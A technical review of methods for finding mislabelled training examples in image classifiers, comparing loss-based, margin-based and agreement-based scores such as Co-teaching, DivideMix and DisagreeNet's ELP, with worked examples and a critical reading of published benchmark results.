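The simplest way to use the loss is to train one network on the examples that it currently fits best. A network that wrongly selects a mislabelled example then trains on it, which lowers the example's loss and makes the network more likely to select it again. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this cycle with two networks that choose examples for each other. They start from different random weights and process the same mini-batches:

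1. Network A calculates the loss of every example in the mini-batch and selects the share R with the smallest losses. Network B does the same.
2. Network A updates its weights on the examples that B selected, and B updates its weights on the examples that A selected.
3. After each epoch, R falls according to a schedule.

At epoch t, the share to keep is

R(t) = 1 − τ × min(t/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate, which the user has to know or estimate. With 20% noise and batches of 128, each network selects about 115 examples at epoch 5 and about 102 from epoch 10 onwards. Keeping nearly everything at the start does little harm, because the networks have not yet begun to memorise, and it gives them enough data to learn the general patterns that make the loss informative.

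The networks exchange selections because they make partly different mistakes. If A has begun to memorise a cat labelled "frog", it passes the picture to B. B has not memorised it, so B's loss on the picture may still be large, and B would then leave it out of the selection it passes to A. This protection is weaker if both networks tend to predict the same wrong label.

Co-teaching drops a fixed share of every batch, so even a perfect ranking lets some wrong labels through. At 20% noise, a batch of 128 contains 25.6 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If a batch contains 32, the networks drop 26 and train on at least six wrong labels. This may be one reason why Han and colleagues got better accuracy on handwritten digits by dropping 1.25 times the noise rate than by dropping exactly the noise rate. Co-teaching also doesn't produce a list of suspected mislabelled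 examples. Each network makes a new selection in every epoch, so finding the mislabelled examples would require recording how often the networks leave each one out.

#### Fitting a mixture to the loss

Fitting a mixture model to the losses removes the need to know the noise rate. Arazo and colleagues divide every loss by the largest one, so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and refit a mixture of two beta distributions after every epoch. Each example's probability of being mislabelled therefore depends only on the current losses.

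Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, found that the beta fit tends to become too flat and fails under asymmetric noise. They used two bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) instead and combined the fit with an exchange between two networks. The method first trains both networks normally on all the data, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. In each later epoch it does the following:

1. Fit two bell curves to network A's losses, and calculate each example's probability w of belonging to the low-loss curve.
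2. Put examples with w of at least 0.5 in a labelled set for network B, and keep the others as unlabelled images. Use B's losses in the same way to divide the data for A.
3. For each labelled example, blend the given label with the network's own prediction, giving them weights of w and 1 − w.
4. For each unlabelled image, average the predictions of both networks and use the result as its label.
5. Sharpen these blended and guessed labels, then train on mixtures of pairs of images and their labels.

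For example, suppose w is 0.7 for a picture labelled "dog", and the network predicts 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". The blended label is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73% "dog" and 27% "cat". Sharpening squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 88% and 12%. Training on this picture still mostly pushes the network towards "dog", because w is fairly high.

The fit in step 1 fails if the network memorises the labels during the first few epochs. Under asymmetric noise, the network quickly becomes confident about wrong labels as well as right ones, so almost all the losses end up near zero. If the largest loss is 10 and nearly all the others are below 0.1, nearly all the rescaled values are below 0.01, and there are no longer two groups to fit. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the entropy of the network's probabilities from the loss in the early epochs. Entropy is highest when the probability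 is spread evenly over the classes, so this penalises confident predictions and keeps the losses further from zero.

### Averaging over the epochs

An example's latest loss helps identify a wrong label only until the network fits that label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* describes a remedy that sums each example's losses over all epochs so far. This sum still separates clean from mislabelled examples after their latest losses become similar, because a label the network learned late has accumulated a large loss.

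*O2U-Net* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) also averages the loss, but changes the training to make the average more informative. It adjusts training settings so that one ordinary network moves back and forth between overfitting and underfitting, hence the name "overfitting to underfitting". The network memorises wrong labels when it overfits and should lose many of them again when it underfits, while keeping the general patterns. A mislabelled example therefore has a large loss several times during training, whereas in an ordinary run it has one long stretch of large loss before the network memorises it permanently. After ranking the examples, the method trains a new network on the cleaned data.

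Clean but difficult examples also have a large average loss, because their loss stays high for much of training. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) therefore subtracts a bonus from each example's average loss, and the bonus is larger for examples the network has rarely selected. This gives those examples another chance, but mislabelled examples are also rarely selected, so the bonus has to start small.

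#### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues average the margin instead of the loss. At epoch t, with z for the raw scores and y for the given label, the margin is

M(t) = z_y(t) − the largest z_k(t) among the other classes k

When a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", thousands of correctly labelled birds outweigh the one wrong label for most of training, so the margin stays negative. For a correctly labelled picture of a dog, the margin becomes positive early and keeps growing.

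The margin is positive exactly when the network predicts the given label. ELP with one network is therefore the share of epochs with a positive margin, while the area under the margin also takes into account the margin's size at each epoch.

For K classes, the loss L and the margin M are also closely related:

ln(1 + e^(−M)) ≤ L ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) × e^(−M))

When the margin M is very negative, the loss is close to −M, to within about ln(K − 1), or 2.2 for ten classes. When the margin is large and positive, the loss is almost zero. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 and a margin of 10 gives 0.00005. Averaged over many epochs, a margin of 10 instead of 5 therefore raises an example's mean margin substantially but barely changes its mean loss, which depends mostly on the epochs when the example was hard to fit.

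The table classifies the methods under the three-part scheme and includes ELP for comparison. All of them are in-sample except confident learning in its usual form.

| Method | What it measures | How it combines the epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Loss | Latest only |
| Beta mixture of Arazo and colleagues | Loss | Latest only |
| DivideMix | Loss | Latest only |
| O2U-Net | Loss | Mean |
| Area under the margin | Margin | Mean |
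| Wrong event | Mismatch | Sum |
| Late Stopping | Mismatch | First epoch with a match |
| Confident learning | Probability against a class average | One epoch |
| ELP | Mismatch, reversed | Mean, over all networks |

### One photograph under five scores

Suppose a network trains for five epochs on three classes, and one of its training photographs, A, shows a cat but is labelled "dog". The network predicts "cat" in the first three epochs, then memorises the wrong label in the fourth.

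| Epoch | Raw scores for cat, dog, frog | Probability of "dog" | Loss | Margin | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 37% | 0.98 | −0.2 | No |
| 2 | 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 35% | 1.05 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 | 3.0, 2.0, 0 | 26% | 1.35 | −1.0 | No |
| 4 | 3.0, 4.0, 0 | 72% | 0.33 | +1.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.0, 6.0, 0 | 98% | 0.02 | +4.0 | Yes |

The last-epoch loss is 0.02, the mean loss is 0.75, the mean margin is 0.66, and ELP is 2/5, or 0.4. Pickler and colleagues propose a fifth score, which averages the probabilities and then takes the margin between the logarithms of the averages. The average probability is 54% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", so this margin is ln(0.54/0.40), or about 0.28.

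Three other photographs make it easier to see what these numbers mean:

- B shows a cat labelled "frog". The network's raw scores in the first three epochs are the same as for A. It memorises "frog" in epoch 4, with scores of 3, 2 and 4, and reaches 2, 0 and 6 in epoch 5.
- C shows a correctly labelled cat of an unusual breed. The network takes it for a dog until epoch 4, and its scores are those of A with "cat" and "dog" swapped.
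- D shows a correctly labelled but blurred cat. The network gives it scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 in every epoch, so it always predicts "cat" but is never confident.

| Photograph | Label | Last-epoch loss | Mean loss | Mean margin | Margin of mean probabilities | ELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cat labelled "dog" | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| B: cat labelled "frog" | Wrong | 0.02 | 1.62 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.4 |
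| C: unusual cat | Right | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| D: blurred cat | Right | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The last-epoch loss doesn't identify the wrong labels here, because the network has memorised both of them and has its lowest confidence in a correct one. The other scores give conflicting results for B, C and D.

ELP gives B and C the same score, although the network gave B's label, "frog", a much lower probability than C's label, "cat". At epoch 3, the probabilities were 4% for B and 26% for C. ELP counts both as mismatches and ignores how close the network came to predicting the given label. That closeness is the best evidence in a single run that B is mislabelled and C is a cat of an unusual breed that is hard to classify. The mean loss and both margins keep this information and rank B as by far the most suspicious.

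The same information is misleading for A and D. A dog looks somewhat like a cat, so the network gives A's wrong label, "dog", 37% of the probability in the first epoch, long before memorising it. This lowers A's mean loss to 0.75, just below that of D, which is blurred but correctly labelled. Both margins also rank D as more suspect than A. ELP ranks them correctly because the wrong label scores zero until its probability overtakes that of "cat".

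Plausible wrong labels are common in practice. In CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 that crowd workers relabelled, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the true one, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). Most errors under symmetric noise resemble B, so the loss and the margin add useful information. Most errors under asymmetric noise, and many human errors, resemble A, so it may be better to leave the loss and the margin out.

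A's mean margin is also high because its margin in the last epoch is +4. If training stopped after epoch 3, the mean margins would be −0.57 for A, −2.0 for B, −0.57 for C and 0.2 for D, and the two mislabelled photographs would rank below D. This is why Pleiss and colleagues stop at the first drop in the learning rate, before the network memorises most wrong labels. ELP is less sensitive to late memorisation because one epoch can add at most 1/E to the score, however confident the network becomes.

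No score in the table separates A from C, because the network treated them identically. Training other networks may separate them if most of those networks learn the unusual cat early and the false "dog" label late.

### Networks that train together

DisagreeNet trains its networks independently and compares their predictions with the given labels throughout training. Several other methods also use two or more networks, but they let the networks affect each other's training, look at one point in training at a time, or compare the networks only with each other. These methods aim to produce a good classifier, so none of them needs to make a final decision about whether each example is mislabelled.

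#### Learning from disagreement

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, train two networks and update both only on examples where their predictions differ. Their reasoning starts from what happens late in ordinary training. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a network predicts the true class for 99% of pictures. Out of 1,000 examples, its prediction differs from the given label on about 8 of the 800 clean ones and nearly all of the 200 mislabelled ones. Around 96% of the examples that still cause large updates are therefore mislabelled.

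If the two networks' disagreements are unrelated to the given labels, about 20% of the examples they disagree on are mislabelled, the same share as in the whole dataset. The networks disagree on fewer examples as they improve, so the number of updates still falls. This method, usually called Decoupling, stops wrong labels from dominating late training but does not try to remove them, a limitation that Han and colleagues criticise.

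Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that a simple version of the rule with two linear classifiers makes a limited number of updates. The limit grows with 1/(1 − 2μ)², where μ is the share of flipped labels, so it is 25 times as high at 40% noise as with no noise. The resulting classifier may still be poor. They constructed data on which two randomly started classifiers almost always end with an error rate of at least one in eight, even with no wrong labels. Two identical classifiers would never update. They advise training both normally for a while before switching to the rule.

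Disagreement has almost the opposite role in Decoupling from the one it has in DisagreeNet. Decoupling treats an example on which the networks differ as worth learning from, while DisagreeNet treats an example as possibly mislabelled if only some networks predict its given label for much of training. The two views are compatible because Decoupling does not claim that the labels it trains on are right.

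Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, combined the rule with Co-teaching. They noticed that the two networks in Co-teaching become more alike during training, as measured by the distance between their output probabilities. Once the networks are alike, exchanging examples is no better than each network choosing its own. The paper's method, Co-teaching+, keeps only the examples in a mini-batch for which the networks predict different classes. Each network then selects the examples with the smallest losses from these and passes them to the other network to train on. If the networks differ on 20 of 128 examples and the share to keep is 70%, each trains on about 14 examples.

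For real datasets, where the noise rate is uncertain, Yu and colleagues continue to lower the share of examples they keep after the tenth epoch. With an estimated noise rate of 30%, the share falls from 70% at epoch 10 to 40% at the last epoch. All this filtering leaves few examples, and at a very high noise rate there may be too few to learn from.

Co-teaching+ deliberately keeps its networks different. Separately trained networks differ only because of their random starting weights and batch orders, and DisagreeNet measures these natural differences. Disagreement that the training procedure maintains artificially is much weaker evidence about whether a label is wrong.

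#### Pushing the networks towards agreement

JoCoR, short for "joint training with co-regularization", does the reverse. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, argue that two different networks will agree on most correct labels and are unlikely to agree on an incorrect one. They train both networks with one joint loss:

joint loss = (1 − λ) × (loss of network 1 + loss of network 2) + λ × D

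D measures how far apart the two networks' predicted probabilities are. It is the sum, over the classes, of (p − q) × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give the class. In each mini-batch, both networks train on the examples with the smallest joint loss.

For a picture labelled "dog", suppose one network gives 30% to "dog" and 70% to "cat", and the other gives 60% and 40%. Their losses add up to 1.71 and D is 0.38, so with λ = 0.5 the joint loss is 1.05. If both networks give 45% to "dog" and 55% to "cat" for a second picture with the same label, D is 0 and the joint loss is 0.80. JoCoR would select the second picture before the first, although the average probability of "dog" is 45% for both.

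The joint loss includes the given label, so two networks that agree on "cat" still produce a large loss for the label "dog". In that respect JoCoR is closer to ELP than Decoupling is. But training the networks to agree removes their independence. If one memorises a wrong label, the D term pulls the other towards it, so their agreement is no longer separate evidence that the label is right. An ELP calculated from two JoCoR networks would therefore not be useful as an average of two independent runs.

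#### Requiring a consensus

Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, start from almost the same observation as DisagreeNet, that networks resemble one another in the patterns they learn and differ in what they memorise. At a noise rate of 20%, they take the 80% of examples with the smallest loss for each of several networks, and train only on the examples that are in every one of these sets. They tried three sources of variation:

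- **Separate networks.** Five networks train independently for ten epochs, and after that they all train on the examples they have in common.
- **Random passes.** One network processes each example several times while randomly switching off some of its units.
- **Recent epochs.** One network uses its small-loss examples from the current epoch and the four before it.

Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 examples have wrong labels, and each of five networks selects 40,000 examples, including 3,000 of the mislabelled ones. If the networks memorise wrong labels independently, the chance that a given mislabelled example is in all five sets is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so a filter that keeps only examples in all five sets leaves about 24 of them. If all five networks memorise the same 3,000, the filter removes none of those.

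The version with separate networks is the closest of these methods to DisagreeNet, but it differs in two ways. First, it requires a unanimous vote at one moment, so a single network that is slow to learn a clean example is enough to exclude it. ELP instead averages the votes of all the networks over every epoch. Second, after ten epochs all the networks train on the same filtered examples, so a wrong label that passes the filter reaches every network and they share the resulting mistakes. The version with recent epochs combines results over time, as ELP does, but uses only the five most recent epochs from one network.

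#### Two networks choose for a third

*PASS* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains three networks, and each pair selects examples for the third. For every example, it calculates the cosine similarity between the pair's lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if the two networks put all their probability on different classes. Examples above a cut-off go to the third network as clean and the rest as noisy, and the networks then swap roles. Garg and colleagues use PASS to replace the selection step in methods such as DivideMix.

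The cut-off comes from Otsu's method, which tries every possible value t and takes the one with the largest

w₁ × w₂ × (m₁ − m₂)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of examples on each side of t, and m₁ and m₂ are their average similarities. Unlike the beta mixture, it assumes no particular shape for the two groups, but it will divide the data in two even if every label is right.

The similarity calculation does not use the given label. Suppose a cat is labelled "dog", and one network gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5% while the other gives 90% and 10%. The similarity is 0.998, so PASS treats the wrong label as clean, although both networks give it a probability of 10% or less. ELP would count two mismatches. Garg and colleagues expect wrong labels to produce low similarity because each one affects the two networks differently. That can happen only after the label has started to influence their predictions,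 so PASS relies on partial memorisation, while ELP's signal is clearest in the epochs before memorisation begins.

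## How the methods compare in experiments

In the 2022 study that introduced DisagreeNet, Shwartz and colleagues judged the method mainly by training a new classifier on the examples it had not flagged and measuring that classifier's test accuracy. This accuracy depends on the classifier and its training as well as on which examples were flagged, so several of the study's largest margins are hard to interpret.

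### Accuracy after deleting the flagged examples

For each noisy dataset, the team trained ten networks, calculated ELP, fitted the beta mixture and deleted every flagged example. They then trained a new network on the remaining examples. They did this three times and reported the average accuracy. Their main results come from DenseNet on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, and from ResNet-50 on Clothing1M and Animal-10N.

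They trained two reference networks themselves. One used only the clean examples, to give a rough upper limit on accuracy. The other used what remained after they deleted as many random examples as there were wrong labels, which leaves the noise rate unchanged. The figures for area under the margin came from the 2020 paper by Pleiss and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and noise | Random deletion | Area under the margin | DisagreeNet | Clean examples only |
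|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 79.3 | 58.7 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 65.5 | 65.5 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 49.1 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 44.6 | 40.2 | 61.3 | 75.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40% symmetric | 29.9 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Clothing1M, about 38% wrong | – | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |

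DisagreeNet leads in every row, by 33 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. On Clothing1M it leads by only 0.4 points, and there is no clean-data figure to compare with. The Clothing1M test set has about 10,000 photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly half a point from chance alone, and the two methods are level on that dataset. On Animal-10N, deleting the flagged examples raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1%, but the study has no figure for area under the margin.

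### Different networks behind the copied figures

The random-deletion results suggest that the comparison with area under the margin may not be fair. Random deletion can't improve a dataset, since it removes clean and mislabelled examples in equal proportion. A method that finds any wrong labels should therefore not lose to it. Yet random deletion matches area under the margin on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise and beats it in four of the study's twelve artificial settings, including by 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise.

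This is because the two papers trained different networks in different ways. Pleiss and colleagues used ResNet-32, a fairly small network, for CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, and trained on 45,000 CIFAR images. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, this network reached only 61.0% accuracy when trained on the clean examples alone. Area under the margin reached 61.3% in the same setting, so it had no room left to improve. The DenseNet reached 75.4% when trained on the clean examples alone, and DisagreeNet scored 3.6 points below that.

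The next table subtracts each method's accuracy from its own ceiling, which is the accuracy from training on clean examples only. This removes part of the advantage of a better network. Smaller numbers are better, and a negative number means the method beat its ceiling.

| Dataset and noise | Area under the margin | DisagreeNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 2.8 | 3.0 |
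| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40% symmetric | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 30.5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 21.0 | 13.7 |

Under symmetric noise, area under the margin comes closer to its ceiling than DisagreeNet does to its own in every comparison. DisagreeNet does better only under asymmetric noise, and its advantage is large only at 40%. Even there, the comparison mostly reflects the choice of cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues attribute their method's poor result to the probes that set the cut-off, which score lower than consistently mislabelled examples and so cause the method to flag too few. The margin may still have ranked the examples well.

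The choice of epoch also favours the newer method. Shwartz and colleagues report test accuracy at the best epoch of retraining. A network that trains on leftover wrong labels often peaks and then gets worse as it memorises them, so the reported accuracy leaves out the later decline. Finding the peak on a real noisy dataset would require correctly labelled held-out images, which DisagreeNet is supposed to make unnecessary. For this reason, Pleiss and colleagues did not stop early.

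Differences in network, training and epoch can together change accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training on all the data ended at 56.7% in the 2020 paper, while random deletion reached 81.6% in the 2022 paper with fewer images. The results differ by about 25 points, although neither used a detection method.

One comparison in the 2022 paper uses the same nine-layer convolutional network for every method. DisagreeNet receives the true noise rate and is compared with O2U-Net and the ensemble consensus method of Lee and Chung, which also need it. DisagreeNet beat the consensus method by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, and by 7 to 8 points on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, DisagreeNet scored 86.9% and the consensus method 86.5%. Another table in the same paper compares DisagreeNet's 91.9% with a DenseNet to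 the consensus method's same 86.5%. Most of that apparent 5.4-point lead disappears when both methods use the small network.

### Errors in the tables

The nine-layer comparison lists identical DisagreeNet accuracies on CIFAR-100 for symmetric and asymmetric noise, 67.99% at 20% noise and 62.89% at 40%. Two different experiments are unlikely to match to two decimal places at both noise levels. In the main results, with DenseNet, accuracy under the two kinds of noise differs by 3.4 points at 20% and by 10.5 points at 40%. Someone probably copied one pair of entries into the other's rows. The paper doesn't show which pair is right, so DisagreeNet's apparent 15-point lead over the consensus method at 40% asymmetric noise is unusable.

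The Tiny ImageNet figures are also inconsistent. The main table gives DisagreeNet 64.5% and 58.5% at 20% and 40% symmetric noise, while a later table gives 62.5% and 55.7% for what appears to be the same experiment. Each figure has a reported standard error of 0.4 points or less, so chance does not explain the gap. DisagreeNet beats the copied baselines with either set, but at 40% noise it is 2.3 points below the clean-data ceiling in the main table and 5.1 points below it in the later one. Shwartz's thesis, from December 2022, repeats both discrepancies.

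These mistakes don't affect the main CIFAR results, but because of them, differences of two or three points in this study deserve little weight.

### Changing only the score

A more informative experiment in the 2022 paper keeps the ten networks and the beta mixture but replaces ELP with either the cross-entropy loss or the margin, averaged over all networks and epochs. Any difference in which examples are flagged must then come from the score or from how well the beta mixture fits it.

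On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, ELP, the loss and the margin all did well. With asymmetric noise, ELP had a clearly higher F1 than the other two, and its estimates of the noise rate were much closer to the true rate. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. In some symmetric-noise settings on other datasets, the loss or the margin flagged wrong labels slightly better than ELP.

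Shwartz and colleagues suggest that ELP does better because it ignores the probability a network gives a wrong label before the network predicts that label, as in the earlier example of the cat labelled "dog".

This experiment can't rule out a second explanation. At 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the average loss and the average margin each formed a single peak, where a mixture of two curves has trouble placing a cut-off. The loss and the margin might therefore rank the examples nearly as well as ELP and do worse only because the cut-off is in the wrong place. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the rankings without a fitted cut-off.

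### The missed share at the noise rate

Pickler and colleagues compared rankings in this way in October 2025, in the most systematic benchmark of detection methods so far. Each method flags the same number of examples, equal to the number of wrong labels in the dataset, starting with the most suspicious. The measure is the share of wrong labels that it still misses:

missed share = wrong labels not flagged / all wrong labels

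If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, each method flags 10,000 examples. A method that finds 9,400 of the wrong labels misses 600, or 6%, and also flags 600 clean examples. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 94%, so one number describes the result. Random flagging misses, on average, 80% of the wrong labels at a noise rate of 20%, and 60% at a noise rate of 40%.

The measure corresponds to the case where an expert checks every flagged example and always gives the right label. The missed share is then the fraction of the original errors that remain after cleaning. Real reviewers make mistakes, but the ranking of the methods stays the same if those mistakes don't depend on which method flagged the example.

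The benchmark covers 25 variants of detection methods in 17 settings. Six use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with artificial label noise, four use real labelling errors, and seven use tables of numbers, such as sensor readings, with 20% symmetric noise. The team used a nine-layer convolutional network for the CIFAR images, larger residual networks for the web photographs and small fully connected networks for the tables. They tuned training for each setting and stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out examples with noisy labels.

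The benchmark covers only methods that work from the record of an ordinary training run. It excludes methods that change the training or rely on large pretrained models, so its results don't show whether those would do better. It also leaves out DisagreeNet, and the closest method it includes is Mean-CPD, which ranks examples exactly as ELP does with one network.

### Which one-network score ranks best

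The table gives the missed share, in percent, for five scores on the image datasets. "First match" is the number of epochs before the network first predicts the given label, so it measures only learning time.

| Dataset and noise | Last-epoch loss | Mean margin | Mean-CPD | Mean probability, then margin | First match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 22.0 |
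| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 8.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 12.6 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 9.6 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10N worst, 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
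| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 35.1 | 42.8 |

Methods that use the whole training run usually do better than those that use only the last epoch. The gain is largest where the network has memorised many labels by the end of training. On a tabular dataset of human activities, the last-epoch loss missed 33.9% of the wrong labels, while Mean-CPD missed 6.3%.

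The ranking of the averaged scores depends on the kind of error. Mean-CPD is better than the mean margin under pairflip but worse under symmetric noise, where the gap is large on CIFAR-100. The margin of the mean probabilities is the most reliable choice overall. On the image datasets, it was never more than two points behind the best of the 25 variants, and it was the best on both versions of CIFAR-10N and on Clothing1M.

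Pickler and colleagues overstate their results when they call this score near-optimal in all 17 settings. On Cardiotocography, a small dataset of fetal heart recordings, it missed 30.6% of the wrong labels, while a method that clusters the margins over time missed 20.9%. On the human-activity data it missed 8.3%, while the best method missed 3.9%. The clustering method is a poor default, though, because its results vary so much. One version missed the smallest share of any method on CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, 5.3%, but missed 40.9% on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise.

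Food-101N is the only image dataset with real errors where the margin seems to hurt. The average probability of the given label alone did best there, with a missed share of 33.1%, and Mean-CPD was close behind at 33.4%. Pickler and colleagues don't know the reason, because the dataset records only whether a checked label is right, not what the true label is.

Results vary much more between datasets than between the better scores. With a real error rate of 9%, the best method misses nearly a quarter of the errors, and on Food-101N it misses a third. Switching from Mean-CPD to the best score improves the result by 0.4 points on aggregate CIFAR-10N and 1.2 points on Clothing1M. On datasets like these, a substantial number of errors are likely to remain whichever averaged score one uses.

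#### Matches against probabilities

The benchmark answers the question that the 2022 experiment left open. With no fitted cut-off, the share of matches still ranks consistent errors better than the loss does:

| Dataset and noise | Mean loss | Mean margin | Mean-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 15.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 47.1 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
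| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 9.8 | 9.0 | 12.5 |

The benchmark therefore supports the explanation by Shwartz and colleagues, using a different team, network and measure. At least part of ELP's advantage under asymmetric noise comes from better ranking. The margin degrades much less than the loss because it compares the given label with the highest-scoring alternative, while the loss depends only on the given label's probability.

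Averaging over too many epochs explains part of the mean loss's disadvantage on CIFAR-10 but little of it on CIFAR-100. When Pickler and colleagues chose the epochs using checked labels for 1% of the training data, the share of mislabelled examples that the mean loss missed fell from 15.9% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, but only from 46.9% to 41.6% on CIFAR-100.

Counting matches is a disadvantage on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. With 100 classes, a network may never predict the label of a difficult clean photograph during training. Many mislabelled photographs also have zero matches, so counting can't separate them from the difficult clean ones, but the margin still can. Training more networks would break only some of these ties, because an example whose label no network ever predicts still has an ELP of 0.

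#### Learning time alone

The first epoch with a match is a poor score in every image setting. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, it misses 22.0% of the wrong labels, about four times as many as Mean-CPD. On a tabular mushroom dataset, it misses 43.7%, compared with 0.2% for Mean-CPD.

The gap between the two scores comes from networks that switch back and forth between predictions. Suppose a network is trained on a picture of a cat labelled "dog". It briefly predicts "dog" at epoch 3, then predicts "cat" until it memorises the wrong label at epoch 60. The first match is at epoch 3, so the example looks as easy as a clean one, but the share of matches over 100 epochs is only about 0.4.

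Accidental matches of this kind should be more common when there are few classes. With 100 classes, an unstable early prediction rarely matches a random label. That may be why the first match does almost as well as Mean-CPD on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise (13.3% versus 12.5%) but far worse on CIFAR-10.

This result shows that the time at which a network learns an example is a noisy measurement, and that most of the usable information is in how consistently the network predicts the label afterwards. ELP captures this consistency because it counts every epoch. The result also affects how to understand the theory behind DisagreeNet, since descriptions of the method, including the one by Shwartz and colleagues, refer to learning time.

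#### Confident learning and cross-validation

Confident learning, in its usual form with held-out examples, did worse than simpler scores in most settings. The version that flags every example whose predicted class differs from its given label missed 33.1% of the mislabelled examples on CIFAR-10 and 63.1% on CIFAR-100, both with pairflip noise.

Confident learning and the clustering method normally determine how many examples to flag, so comparing them at a fixed number could be unfair. Pickler and colleagues checked this by running three versions of confident learning and the clustering method without a fixed number, then flagging equally many examples with the mean-probability margin. The margin missed fewer wrong labels in 39 of 40 comparisons on the image datasets.

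Holding examples out also hurt the mean margin. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, the share of mislabelled examples it missed rose from 8.3% to 18.7% when each network scored only examples outside its training set. One possible reason, besides the smaller training sets, is that separately trained networks may produce scores on different scales. Cross-validation did improve the last-epoch scores where the network had memorised many wrong labels, as on the human-activity data, but stopping training earlier achieves the same thing without the extra networks.

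### One network or ten

Every in-sample score in the 2025 benchmark comes from one network, whereas DisagreeNet normally uses ten, so the benchmark does not directly measure how much the other nine contribute.

The two studies overlap enough for a rough comparison. The missed share is calculated with a fixed number of flags, so one minus the missed share of Mean-CPD equals the F1 of one-network ELP when the noise rate is known. Shwartz and colleagues give the F1 of one and ten networks when the beta mixture sets the cut-off. All rows have 20% noise, and the benchmark's asymmetric rows use pairflip.

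| Dataset and noise | One network, rate known | One network, fitted cut-off | Ten networks, fitted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 0.924 | 0.861 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 0.944 | 0.553 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 0.823 | 0.727 | 0.737 |

With asymmetric noise, one network with a known noise rate did better than ten networks with a fitted cut-off on both datasets. The architectures and training settings differed, so the exact gaps mean little. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two one-network columns (0.944 and 0.553) is probably too large for architecture alone to explain. This suggests that one network can rank the examples well but the beta mixture puts the cut-off in the wrong place, and that extra networks help in good part by making the distribution easier to split. If so, checking a few hundred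 random labels to estimate the noise rate might achieve more than training nine more networks, with a small fraction of the compute.

A proper test of this would give both sides the same amount of computation. A competing method could use the computation of the ten runs to train one much larger network or to search for better training settings, or it could keep the ten networks and replace ELP with the mean-probability margin. The benchmark's one-network results already include some search for better settings, because Pickler and colleagues tuned each setting by hand before they scored anything.

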